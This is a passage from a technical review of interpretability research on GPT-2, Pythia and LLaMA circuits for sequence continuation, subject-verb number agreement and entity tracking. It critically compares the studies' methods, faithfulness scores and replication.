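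Activation patching between tasks could also test this. A researcher could take head 9.1's output from a prompt whose latest number is 6 and insert it into the model's run on a prompt whose latest month is April. If the head writes a place in a sequence and other components determine the form, the prediction should move from "May" towards "July". A shift towards "7" would suggest that the head's output is specific to numerals.

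*Successor Heads* reports something close to this in Pythia-1.4B. The researchers learned one projection that extracts an item's place from MLP0's output and another that extracts the sequence it belongs to. When they combined the place of one item with the sequence of another, the resulting vector decoded to the right token every time on held-out pairs. The method also worked for Roman numerals other than I, V and X, although the training data included no Roman numerals. The model apparently read those three as letters, so "I" counted as 9. But when the researchers passed the combined vectors through the successor head, the output was not always the next item. The sequences therefore share a representation of place in that model, but the head also seems to depend on information that the two projections don't separate cleanly.

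## Making the verb agree with its subject in number

Number means whether a word is singular or plural. English verbs have to match their subjects in number, so "the key" takes "is" and "the keys" takes "are". To continue "The keys to the cabinet" correctly, a model has to recognise that "keys" is plural, carry this information past the singular word "cabinet", and raise the score of "are" at the end of the prompt.

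The mechanism GPT-2 uses for agreement may depend on the sentence. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) applied causal mediation analysis, which Vig and colleagues had used to study gender bias, to several sizes of GPT-2. The researchers switched the subject between singular and plural and measured how much the resulting change in each neuron affected the choice of verb. They found two mechanisms, one of which is active only when the verb comes directly after the subject. The same test on attention heads showed no consistent pattern.

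Two later studies of GPT-2 small seem to conflict on how much of the model the task involves. In one, the circuit grew to cover most of the attention heads as the prompts became more varied. The other traced the subject's number to part of a single attention layer.

### A circuit for "walks" and "walk"

*Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025), a single-author project limited to 80 hours, starts with the prompt "Alice", where "walks" is right and "walk" is wrong. It then varies the prompt with six on/off switches, which make the subject plural, replace the name with a pronoun, add "not", add an opening word such as "Surprisingly", change the tense, or use a verb with an irregular past tense. The switches give 64 combinations, with 100 prompts for each.

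The search for a circuit works as follows.

1. Patch each head with its activation from a prompt in which one condition, such as the subject's number, is reversed. Rank the heads by how much this changes the logit difference between the two verb forms.
2. Go down the ranking and add a head to the circuit if it improves accuracy, which is the share of prompts where the right form scores higher than the wrong one. Ablate every head outside the circuit by replacing its output with its output on a randomly chosen prompt.
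3. Stop when accuracy no longer improves meaningfully.
4. For each harder setting, keep the base circuit and add more heads in the same way.

| Setting | Example | Right / wrong verb | Heads in circuit | Circuit accuracy | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Alice | walks / walk | 12 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Pronoun | She | walks / walk | 22 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Plural | Alice and Bob | walk / walks | 23 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
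| Negation | Alice does not | walk / walks | 29 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Past tense | Alice | walked / walk | 55 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Opening word | Surprisingly, Alice | walks / walked | 82 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Irregular verb | Alice | eats / eat | 97 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| All combined | | | 125 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. Africa reports different accuracies for the full model elsewhere in the paper, such as 0.63 instead of 0.70 on the base prompts, without explaining the difference.

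### How small the circuit is

The largest circuit has 125 different heads, or 87 percent of GPT-2 small's 144. The lists in the appendix give only layer and head numbers, and no head appears twice. The paper's abstract, however, refers to "component–token pairs", and says that near-model performance on the base task needs only a small fraction of them. A count of pairs would include a head once for each position where it works, so 125 pairs could mean far fewer than 125 heads. The paper calls the largest circuit an expansion of 125 heads, but the list includes the original 12, so the search added 113.

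Even this circuit is not very faithful. Ablating only the other 19 heads lowers accuracy from 1.00 to 0.80, although Africa describes them as mostly redundant or irrelevant. A circuit with all 144 heads must match the model, so one with 125 could be reasonably accurate even if its heads were poorly chosen. The study does not compare the circuit with random sets of 125 heads, which would show whether the search chose well.

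The 12-head circuit looks more promising, but the base task is a poor test of agreement. All its subjects are singular, so a circuit that always favored "walks" would get every prompt right. The prompt also ends with "Alice", so the model predicts the verb at the subject's own position, and no head has to move information about the subject's number to another position.

Singular subjects may be a bad place to look for a number signal. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to find features for singular and plural in Pythia-70M. Removing the plural features from a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs, but the singular features had less influence. The paper concludes that the model marks nouns as plural and treats singular as the absence of that mark. *The Emergence and Sparsification of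 a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Pythia-1B, where the neurons that carry number respond strongly to plural subjects but respond to singular ones about as they do to words that aren't nouns. If GPT-2 small works this way, the base prompts contain no number signal for a circuit to carry.

Prompts with "Alice and Bob" do require the model to detect a plural subject, and the circuit fails on them. With 23 heads, it gets 53 percent right, close to guessing, while the full model gets 88 percent. Africa suggests that the greedy search may have missed heads that help only in combination, or that feed-forward layers do much of the computation. The search did not cover those layers, which presumably ran normally, as they probably did in the acronym study.

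### What the extra heads are for

Africa interprets the growth as a sign that more complex language needs more of the model. For example, Africa attributes the 97 heads in the irregular setting to the need to memorise irregular forms. But the paper's example is "eats", which is regular in the present tense and irregular only in the past tense, "ate". Memorised forms therefore can't easily explain why "eats" would need 85 more heads than "walks".

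Three of the other settings don't test agreement. After "does not", the verb is "walk" whatever the subject, because "does" takes the singular form instead. "Walked" is also the same for singular and plural subjects. With an opening word, the wrong answer in the paper's example is "walked", so that example tests tense.

This probably also explains why GPT-2 does best in what should be the hardest setting, a result that Africa finds surprising. The accuracy of 1.00 can't be an average over all 64 combinations, because many of them score much lower. It matches the combination with all six switches on, which would give a prompt like "Yesterday, they did not". GPT-2 can then predict the plain form of the verb without identifying who "they" are or how many. The largest circuit is therefore weak evidence of how GPT-2 tracks number.

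The lists of heads also suggest that the search did not find different heads for different kinds of language. Nine of the ten heads added for pronouns are among the eleven added for plurals, and all nine appear in every other expanded circuit. The search seems to go through much the same heads each time and stop at different points, so a larger circuit may just mean that accuracy kept improving for longer.

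Africa tentatively assigned roles to some of the base heads by looking at their attention in four short sentences, such as "Alice and Bob walk". For instance, head 1.1 attends to "and", while 0.8 and 1.0 spread their attention over all the earlier words. But these sentences already contain the verb, whereas the model has to choose the verb before reading it. Africa says that the analysis isn't conclusive and that many of the later heads may simply be attending to the first token.

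### Training a mask to find the subject's number

In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) tested the hypothesis that GPT-2 tracks whether the subject is singular or plural. If it does, some part of the model should produce one kind of output for singular subjects and another for plural ones. They used circuit probing to look for such a part within one attention or feed-forward layer at a time.

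The method leaves the model's weights unchanged and gives each neuron, here a column in one of the layer's weight matrices, a mask value m_n of 0 or 1. A value of 0 switches the neuron off. The researchers run a batch of b sentences through the model and collect the masked layer's outputs at the last token. Each sentence has a label y_i, which is singular or plural according to its subject. If s_ij is the cosine similarity between the outputs for sentences i and j, training minimises

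L = −(1/b) Σ_i [ Σ_{j: y_j = y_i} e^(s_ij) / Σ_k e^(s_ik) ] + λ Σ_n m_n.

The fraction is the share of sentence i's total similarity that belongs to sentences with the same label. Suppose a singular sentence has a similarity of 0.9 to one other singular sentence and 0.1 to each of two plural ones. The share is then about 0.53. If a better mask lowers the similarity to each plural sentence to −0.9, the share rises to 0.75. The last term penalises every neuron left on, so the mask keeps only those that help to separate the two groups. Mask values can lie between 0 and 1 during training, but the method gradually pushes each one to 0 or 1.

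A mask trained this way could separate the sentences by information that the model does not use. Lepori and colleagues therefore use two tests. They first take one singular and one plural output as references and classify each new sentence by which reference its output is closer to. Then they switch off only the neurons in the mask and check whether the model still predicts the right verb. As a control, they switch off five random, equally large sets of neurons from outside the circuit.

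The second test is fairly independent of the search, because the training never uses the verb the model predicts. DiffMask+, which Chintam and colleagues used on gender bias, trains its mask to change the model's answer, so a change in the answer is less informative for that method.

Ablation can still mislead if the first test is skipped. In a small model trained to compute a² + b modulo 113, Lepori and colleagues also searched for a circuit that computes b², which the task doesn't require. The circuit they found did not compute b², but removing it destroyed the model's performance.

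### Layer 6

The GPT-2 small experiment used sentence openings with one distracting noun, such as "the authors behind the assistants", and compared the scores of "is" and "are". Each mask was trained on 2,000 examples. The label is the number of the subject, but the mask reads the output at the last word. A layer can therefore separate singular from plural subjects only if information about "authors" has already reached "assistants" or that layer moves it there.

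Most attention layers passed the first test, so the subject's number is available in many places. In the ablations, removing the circuit in layer 6's attention reduced accuracy the most, while removing random neurons there did no harm. Lepori and colleagues show the size of the drops only in charts. Masks trained on feed-forward layers also become more accurate from about layer 6 onward. Those layers can't move information between words, so the subject's number must already have reached the last word by then.

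The circuit also matters for sentences that weren't used to train the mask. The mask substantially reduced accuracy on openings with two distracting nouns, such as "the books by the architects next to the executives". It should not have had this effect if it had learned only the layout of the training sentences.

Individual predictions suggest that the ablation does not simply break the model. After "The surgeons behind the dancer", the model's 15 most likely next tokens normally include "were", "are", "have" and "was". Without the layer 6 circuit, "are" and "have" drop out and "is" appears, but the list still consists of plausible kinds of words. "Were" stays on the list, so the model still has some information that the subject is plural.

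A further experiment tested where GPT-2 first computes whether a noun is singular or plural. The label was the number of the prompt's last noun, which is plural in "the farmer near the parents". The best circuit was in MLP0, and removing it lowered subject–verb agreement almost to chance. Plausibly, MLP0 computes each noun's number, and attention in layer 6 then moves the subject's number to the end of the prompt. How the model uses this signal to raise the score of "are" remains unexplained.

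### Reflexive pronouns

A reflexive pronoun must also agree in number with the word it refers to, as in "the consultants that the parents loved doubted themselves". Lepori and colleagues trained a second mask on such sentences and tested it by comparing "themselves" with "himself", and then with "herself". These comparisons test number, unlike the choice between "he" and "she" after a name, which depends on gender.

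Layer 6's attention again gave the largest drop, for both pronouns and with either one or two distracting nouns. The masks for verbs and pronouns share very few neurons, which surprised Lepori and colleagues and suggests that GPT-2 may not use a single circuit for number in both. Both masks favour heads 6.0, 6.3 and 6.7, though, so each head may carry number information for verbs and pronouns in different parts of its output.

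The small overlap could also mean that the signal is redundant. If several sets of neurons in layer 6 separate singular from plural, each mask would keep only one set because of the penalty on size, and different runs might keep different sets. Training several masks for the same task would show how much overlap to expect. Removing the verb circuit and testing the model on pronouns would show more directly whether the verb and pronoun circuits are separate.

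### How decisive layer 6 is

Layers other than the one with the largest drop may also matter. Lepori and colleagues say these layers show the same pattern less strongly, and the method removes part of only one layer at a time, so it can miss routes that compensate for each other.

In GPT-2 medium, the method found a circuit for reflexive pronouns in layer 7 but none for verbs, because no single removal had much effect. Lepori and colleagues suspect that several layers compute the subject's number redundantly.

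Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, found signs of redundancy in GPT-2 small too. They studied four heads (2.9, 3.6, 4.3 and 6.0) that tend to attend from a verb to its subject. For an opening such as "The woman by the window is", they forced all four to attend only to "window" and compared the probabilities of "amused", which suits the woman, and "dusty", which suits the window. On a scale where 1 means the model treats "woman" as the subject and 0 means it treats "window" as the subject, the average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the correct noun as the subject.

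Redirecting random heads had a larger effect than redirecting these four in 12 percent of simulations. The figure was 3.5 percent with a second measure based on all possible next words, so the evidence that these heads are special is mixed. The experiment also starts after the model has read "is", so it tests how the model uses the subject to interpret a sentence. Different parts of the model may predict the verb.

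Head 6.0 is in this group. It is also one of the three heads that matter most in the layer 6 circuits, and it is in the 12-head circuit for "walks". This overlap may be chance, because a random list of 12 heads would include at least one of those three about 23 percent of the time. Among the verb conjugation circuits, the other two heads, 6.3 and 6.7, appear only in those with 82 heads or more.

### Why the two studies differ

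Much of the disagreement arises because the two studies asked different questions. Africa looked for a set of heads that can choose the verb when all the others are ablated. Such a set has to handle everything needed to predict that kind of verb, including its tense and whether it follows "not". Lepori and colleagues looked for the neurons that compute one property. Their method searches within a single layer, so it could not have found a circuit spread over the whole model. Both answers could be right, since a computation that involves many heads can still depend on one step in layer 6.

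The prompts differ just as much. In the verb conjugation study, the subject often comes directly before the verb, and no other noun competes with it. In the circuit probing study, other words always separate the subject from the verb. Finlayson and colleagues found that GPT-2 handles these two cases partly by different mechanisms, so the studies may have examined different mechanisms. The plurals also differ. MLP0 can detect that "keys" is plural from the word alone, but neither name in "Alice and Bob" is plural, so the model has to combine several words to detect the plural.

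A small circuit can be enough even for varied sentences. In Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues found that 18 neurons and one attention head, 13.7, carry most of the number signal. Mean-ablating this circuit reduced the average difference in log probability between the right and wrong verbs from 3.48 to 0.76, a loss of 78 percent. Replacing the circuit's activations with those from a sentence whose subject had the opposite number changed the difference to −2.29, which is 83 percent of the way to a full reversal.

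The same circuit worked about as well on sentences with a relative clause between subject and verb and on natural sentences from Wikipedia, but it failed when the researchers added an adverb. They chose some of its neurons by hand and don't claim it is complete. *On the Similarity of Circuits Across Languages* found that one attention head in Gemma 2B likewise writes most of the number signal in both English and Spanish.

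These results come from other models, so they don't show that GPT-2 small has an equally compact circuit. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reports that its refined version of edge attribution patching failed completely on subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The failure seemed to disappear in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, although the tests on those models left out the smallest circuits. GPT-2 small may be an awkward case for this task, or the method may have trouble with it.

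The growth from 12 to 125 heads is therefore weak evidence that number tracking spreads through the model as sentences become more complex, because the settings mix agreement with other choices and the search is unreliable. The evidence for layer 6 is better because it includes random controls and new sentence structures, but it covers only one important step of the mechanism. A researcher could connect the two results by removing the layer 6 circuit and testing GPT-2 small on "Alice and Bob". If the model still rated "walk" as more likely than "walks", it would have to be tracking that plural in some other way.

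## Tracking which attribute belongs to which object

Suppose a text describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, followed by a question about the pencil's colour. To answer, a model has to match each colour to its object. Entity tracking is the ability to distinguish several objects and keep track of the information given about each. In the full sense, it also includes updating this information when something changes, such as when someone moves the pencil.

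The circuit usually listed under this name comes from LLaMA-7B, a model Meta released in 2023, not from GPT-2. Its closest GPT-2 counterpart is a circuit in GPT-2 medium that answers questions about coloured objects. Both circuits handle only descriptions in which nothing changes.

### How well GPT-2 tracks objects

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick used GPT-2 medium for *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* because GPT-2 small did so badly on the coloured-objects task. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours in question, but was right only 49.6 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing among the three.

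Most research on entity tracking uses a harder test, which Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster introduced in 2023. A prompt lists the contents of seven boxes and describes up to 12 operations that change them, and the model must then state what the boxes contain. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) points out that if no operation affects a box, a model can copy the answer from the opening description. Text-only models with up to 175 billion parameters failed the full test. GPT-3.5, which had specialised training on code, was the first model to pass. These results suggest that even the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, would fail.

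However, the artificial format may be part of the difficulty. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) replaced the boxes with short stories in which characters carry objects from place to place, and tested whether a model gave the object's correct final location a higher probability than a wrong one. Pythia models improved steadily with size, from 53.5 percent at 70 million parameters to 89.6 percent at 12 billion. The 410-million-parameter model matched the human participants, who averaged 79.3 percent under a time limit.

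GPT-2 small falls between the two smallest Pythia models in size, and GPT-2 medium, with about 355 million parameters, is slightly smaller than the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. So GPT-2 medium might do fairly well on such stories, but Drożdż and Heilbron didn't test it. Pythia's training text included a good deal of code, which seems to help with entity tracking, while GPT-2 was trained mostly on web pages.

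*Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) cites work in which GPT-2 models trained on records of chess games learned to keep track of the game. The main obstacle for OpenAI's released models may therefore be a lack of suitable training rather than GPT-2's architecture.

### Finding the colour of an object

Each coloured-objects prompt contains a worked example followed by a new question. The question might list "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter" and ask for the colour of the pencil. The worked example shows the model that the answer should be a colour. Merullo and colleagues made 1,000 such prompts from 17 kinds of object and eight colours. Their corrupted prompts differed only in which of the three objects the question asked about.

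Using path patching, they worked backwards from the output and found three groups of heads. Haklay and colleagues later listed 27 heads for this circuit:

| Role | Heads | Works at | Attends mostly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token and induction heads | 6.4, 6.15, 7.2, 7.4, 7.11, 8.15, 9.3, 10.12, 10.14 | "pencil" in the question | The first "pencil" or the token after it |
| Content gatherers | 11.6, 11.7, 12.6, 12.14, 12.15, 13.1, 13.3 | The last position | "pencil" and "color" in the question |
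| Mover heads | 10.6, 14.5, 14.14, 15.10, 15.14, 16.0, 16.15, 17.4, 18.12, 19.15, 21.7 | The last position | The three colours |

The first group detects that "pencil" has occurred before. The content gatherers bring this information to the end of the prompt, where it helps the mover heads attend to "blue" and copy it. The list is approximate and omits, for instance, head 18.5, which is among the main movers in the original study.

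How the movers find "blue" is less clear than the table suggests. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so in "a blue pencil" the model can't record at "blue" that a pencil comes next. A mover head therefore can't look for a colour marked as belonging to the pencil. It probably uses position instead, such as the place just before the first "pencil", but the experiments don't establish what the signal contains.

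### Evidence for the three groups

Two mover heads, 15.14 and 16.15, contribute 28 and 13 percent of the logit difference. The best evidence for the content gatherers is that blocking their attention to the relevant words in the question lowered accuracy from 49.6 to 35 percent, close to chance. Blocking attention to the same words in three random heads from those layers left accuracy at 49.9 percent. GPT-2 medium had been only about 16 points above chance, so blocking a few heads removed about nine tenths of that margin.

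Blocking attention to the object in the question was enough to cause the drop, while blocking attention to "color" did no harm. Other parts of the prompt, including the worked example, also indicate that the answer should be a colour.

Merullo and colleagues found further support by repeating the indirect object task in GPT-2 Medium. For each task, they selected the most important 2 percent of heads at each stage of the search. Of the 32 heads selected, 25 were important in both tasks. Several of these heads copy names in one task and colours in the other, so they are probably general copying heads. But the exact overlap depends on the 2 percent cutoff and didn't persist in larger models. Among the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task, the two tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although many of these heads still seemed to be mover heads.

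### Correcting the model's mistakes

When GPT-2 medium gets the colour wrong, it usually names the colour of another object. In the indirect object task, inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the wrong name. These inhibition heads are active in the colour task too, but they spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the worked example, so they don't favour the right colour. Replacing their output with output from corrupted prompts slightly improved the logit difference.

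Merullo and colleagues therefore forced three inhibition heads (12.3, 13.4 and 13.13) and one negative mover head (19.1) to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours:

| Heads with forced attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head | 78.1% |
| Inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| Both | 93.7% |

The combined change introduced no new mistakes. But the researchers had to know the answer to direct the heads to the two wrong colours, so these figures don't show that GPT-2 medium can answer 93.7 percent of the questions by itself. The gain from the negative mover head is unsurprising, since this head lowers the score of whatever it attends to.

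When the inhibition heads attended to the wrong colours, the movers attended less to those colours, and the movers' contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The indirect object circuit predicts this effect, so the result supports the proposed roles of the inhibition heads and movers and the proposed connection between them.

It is unclear why the model doesn't use its inhibition heads properly. Merullo and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that information about the object in question may arrive too late, because the content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13. They also found that mover head 19.15 copies "brown" too readily, which causes many errors when that colour is in the prompt.

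### Finding the right box in LLaMA-7B

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied the box task without any operations. Each prompt contains seven statements such as "The apple is in Box F", with the boxes labeled by random letters, and ends with a query such as "Box F contains the". LLaMA-7B named the right object 66 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for guessing among the seven.

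In the original test, the description and the query had the same wording, so a model could find the answer by matching text. Prakash and colleagues put the object before the label to prevent this. Because the label now comes later, the model's representation at "apple" can't include which box it is in, just as the representation at "blue" can't include "pencil". A head that copies the answer from "apple" therefore has to locate it using something other than the letter F.

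They found four groups of heads, again by path patching backwards from the output:

| Role | Heads in the paper | Heads in the later list | Works at | Attends mostly to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | 5 | First "F" | The statement that contains it |
| Position detectors | 20 | 14 | "F" in the query | First "F" |
| Position transmitters | 7 | 5 | The last position | "F" in the query |
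| Value fetchers | 40 | 40 | The last position | "apple" |

The structure readers collect information about the statement at its label. When "F" appears again in the query, the position detectors use this information to compute the statement's position in the list. The position transmitters carry the result to the end of the prompt, where it becomes part of the value fetchers' query and directs them to "apple", which they copy.

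The paper counts 72 heads, but the list that Haklay and colleagues used has 64, and descriptions of the circuit now often give the smaller number. The difference seems to come from a later experiment on what each head carries, because the 64 are exactly the heads that passed it plus the structure readers. Both totals count a head once for each group it belongs to, so the 72 entries cover 67 different heads, out of 1,024 in the model.

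### Evidence that the heads pass on a position

The experiment patches heads with activations from a second prompt and checks how the answer changes. This invented example combines three tests that Prakash and colleagues ran separately:

- original: the coin is in Box A, the lamp is in Box B, the brush is in Box C; the query is about Box C
- second prompt: the pot is in Box B, the cross is in Box Y, the leaf is in Box Z; the query is about Box B

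If the patched heads carry the object itself, the model should answer "pot". If they carry the label B, it should answer "lamp", which is in Box B in the original prompt. If they carry the position of the relevant statement, which comes first in the second prompt, it should answer "coin".

For each group and each kind of information, the researchers trained a mask to choose a few heads to patch that would raise the score of the predicted answer. All 40 value fetchers carried the object, while 14 of the 20 position detectors and five of the seven position transmitters carried its position. The structure readers didn't clearly carry any of the three kinds of information. Prakash and colleagues named this group after its attention pattern and say its function remains unknown.

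Further tests on the position transmitters suggest that LLaMA counts statements rather than words. When the second prompt had extra words between the object and the box, patching produced the predicted object in 38 percent of cases. Adding a box statement at the start, which the prediction did not count, lowered this to 25 percent. Changing "is in" to "is not in" lowered it to 18 percent, so the statement's meaning seems to matter too.

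Even 38 percent is modest. The model's 66 percent accuracy limits how high the figure could go, but the heads may also use information other than position to find the object.

### Faithfulness and fine-tuning

Prakash and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside the circuit and left the feed-forward layers running. They did this in LLaMA-7B and in three fine-tuned versions, without changing the list of heads:

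| Model | Further training | Full model's accuracy | Circuit's accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, small added matrices | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Faithfulness here is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's. Random sets of the same number of heads scored almost zero, below the 14 percent expected from guessing. Most sets this small therefore fail at the task, but the circuit may not be the only one that works.

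The circuit did less well on completeness. Removing all the value fetchers lowered the circuit's accuracy to zero, but the full model still scored 19 percent without them. Without the position transmitters, the circuit scored 2 percent and the full model 23 percent. Backup heads or other missing components must account for these differences. The structure readers seem less important than their place at the start of the mechanism suggests, because removing them lowered the full model's accuracy only from 66 to 58 percent.

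The claim that all four models use the same circuit rests on its high faithfulness in each. This is nearly true of Vicuna. In the two arithmetic models, the circuit is still present and exceeds LLaMA's original accuracy, but it doesn't account for the whole improvement. The researchers searched these models separately and found circuits of 175 heads, which they describe as roughly containing the original one, although only 54 of its 72 entries reappear in either.

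The circuit from Goat also works in the original LLaMA, where it scored 0.77, compared with 0.66 for the full model. Some of LLaMA's other heads therefore seem to interfere with the answer, and fine-tuning may help partly by reducing this interference.

Prakash and colleagues also ran the same prompt through LLaMA and a fine-tuned model, then patched activations from the fine-tuned model into LLaMA. Patching only the value fetchers' outputs raised LLaMA's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly improves value fetching. But these outputs already contain the answer, including any improvement from earlier layers, so the result doesn't show where the improvement begins. Patching the position transmitters' outputs also raised accuracy substantially, which is better evidence that the fine-tuned models represent position more clearly.

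### How similar the two circuits are

Both circuits find an earlier copy of a word from the question, send a signal to the end of the prompt, and use it to choose which of several items to copy. The item comes before the word that identifies it, so both models probably have to use position, though only the LLaMA study tested this directly.

The studies support their circuits with different kinds of evidence. Prakash and colleagues showed that their circuit can do the task with the other heads ablated, and measured what it was missing. Merullo and colleagues didn't report such a test for the colour circuit. Their strongest evidence is that intervening on one group of heads had the predicted effect on another.

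GPT-2 medium gets half of the colour questions wrong, so its circuit describes a mechanism that often fails. LLaMA-7B is more reliable and chooses among more options, but its circuit has so many heads that one label may not fit every head in a group. An AI agent that Haklay and colleagues built disagreed with the label for some of the value fetchers.

### When the contents of the boxes change

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the work on LLaMA to prompts in which someone puts objects into boxes, removes them or moves them. Most of its results come from CodeLlama-13B, which was further trained on code.

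Tang and colleagues found the same four groups of heads. When a sentence such as "Put the watch into Box 1" adds an object, the model finds it in much the same way as an object in the opening description. For both kinds of sentence, the model uses many of the same value fetchers and position transmitters, and it passes on position through the same part of the residual stream. The structure readers are mostly different heads, but patching them from one kind of sentence to the other preserved performance better than patching any other group. Tang and colleagues conclude that the structure readers, whose role the earlier study couldn't explain, bind objects to boxes.

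Position may be only part of the explanation, though. Tang and colleagues cite 2025 work by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who found at least three binding mechanisms whose importance varies with the context. The positional mechanism was strongest near the beginning and end of the text, which could help explain why patching position alone changed LLaMA's answer in so few cases.

The results also cast doubt on whether the model tracks the boxes as it reads, which would give it an up-to-date record of all of them before the query. Tang and colleagues trained linear probes on the last token to look for such a record. The probes identified the box that held a given object less than 30 percent of the time, while guessing would give about 12 percent. Other probes were nearly 90 percent accurate at detecting whether an object was in the box named in the query, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The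 model seems to gather the relevant statements all at once after the query. A linear probe can miss information that a model stores in a more complex form, but a search for earlier states of the box in earlier layers also found no sign of step-by-step updating.

A sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2" makes the model suppress "jar" as an answer for every box, not just Box 2. This should make the model less likely to name a jar that is still in another box. Tang and colleagues used the mechanism to predict several kinds of error, confirmed them in the model's answers, and partly corrected them by cancelling the suppression signal.

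## How strongly each circuit was tested

Prakash and colleagues measured both how well their box circuit works alone and what it leaves out. Few of the other studies measured both. The two tables below compare the main study of each task, with the indirect object study as a reference.

| Study | Task | Model | Prompts | Corrupted or comparison input | Test of the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
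| Wang and colleagues | Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 100,000 to measure the behaviour | Three unrelated names | Faithfulness, completeness, minimality |
| Mathwin and Corlouer | Pronoun after a name | GPT-2 small | 100 | "That person" | Faithfulness |
| Chintam and colleagues | Pronoun after an occupation | GPT-2 small | 5,083 | "The man" or "The woman" | Retraining the chosen heads |
| García-Carrasco and colleagues | Acronyms | GPT-2 small | 800 | Other words or acronym letters | Faithfulness |
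| Gould, Ong and colleagues | Successor heads | Mostly Pythia-1.4B | 64 numbered lists, plus natural text | None for the successor score | Removing single heads |
| Lan and Barez | Sequences | GPT-2 small | 1,536 per kind of item | Random items of the same kind | Faithfulness, removing single heads |
| Africa | Verb forms | GPT-2 small | 6,400 | One condition reversed | Faithfulness |
| Lepori and colleagues | Subject's number | GPT-2 small | 2,000 to train each mask | Random neurons as a control | Removing the circuit from the model |
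| Merullo and colleagues | Coloured objects | GPT-2 medium | 1,000 | Another object in the question | Redirecting the attention of groups of heads |
| Prakash and colleagues | Objects in boxes | LLaMA-7B | Seven boxes in each | Other objects and boxes | Faithfulness, completeness by group |

| Study | Other kinds of prompt | Peer review | Replication by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Extra mentions of a name | ICLR 2023 | Several studies |
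| Mathwin and Corlouer | None reported | None (hackathon entry) | New search on the same prompts |
| Chintam and colleagues | Two other bias tests | BlackboxNLP 2023 | None known for the ten heads |
| García-Carrasco and colleagues | Made-up words | AISTATS 2024 | None known (partial one by the same team) |
| Gould, Ong and colleagues | Natural text | ICLR 2024 | Yes, in another model |
| Lan and Barez | Other kinds of sequence | EMNLP 2024 | None known for the full circuits |
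| Africa | Six variations, with heads added for each | None known | None known |
| Lepori and colleagues | A second distracting noun | COLM 2024 | None known |
| Merullo and colleagues | Indirect object prompts | ICLR 2024 | None known |
| Prakash and colleagues | Changed wording | ICLR 2024 | Same groups of heads in CodeLlama-13B |

The last column leaves out Haklay and colleagues' swap test, which checks how researchers grouped the heads but not whether the list of heads is right.

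Completeness is the largest gap in the testing. Only Wang and colleagues and Prakash and colleagues tested it, and both found that something was missing. Lan and Barez's results allow a rough version of this test. Their numerals circuit achieves 81 percent of the full model's performance. Removing head 0.1 lowers the circuit's score by 44 points, to about 37 percent, but lowers the full model's by only 5, to about 95 percent. The difference between them grows from 19 points to 58, so the full model must be able to compensate for losing this head in a way that the circuit cannot.

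The studies also differ in how far they went beyond their original prompts. The acronym dataset is large but repeats one sentence pattern, so it doesn't test whether the circuit works on other patterns. Africa varied the sentences more, but the main results cover only circuits with heads already added for each new setting, so they don't show how well the original 12 heads carry over. Gould, Ong and colleagues went furthest by looking at natural text, though they studied a single head, which is easier to follow across different texts than a whole circuit.

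Other researchers have found successor heads and the groups of heads in the box circuit in further models. No one outside the original team seems to have repeated the work on most of the other circuits. The new search for the pronoun circuit reused the 100 original prompts, so it has the same "That person" baseline. Peer review doesn't make up for the lack of replication, since several of the reviewed papers tested only one of the three criteria or none. Wang and colleagues, García-Carrasco and colleagues, and Africa all published their code, so missing code isn't the main obstacle to replication.

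The faithfulness scores aren't on one scale. Some compare logit differences and others compare accuracies, and a ratio of accuracies also counts correct guesses. Africa's circuit for plural subjects gets 53 percent right and the full model gets 88 percent, a ratio of 0.60. But guessing would get 50 percent, so the circuit recovers only 3 of the model's 38 points above chance, or 8 percent. In the box task, guessing gets only 14 percent, so the same correction lowers FLoat's score only from 0.88 to 0.85.

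### Different ablations, different scores

Even with a single measure, a faithfulness score depends on how the researcher removes the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define an ablation:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or neurons;
- whether to remove whole components (nodes) or single connections (edges);
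- what to put in their place;
- whether to treat token positions separately;
- whether to destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

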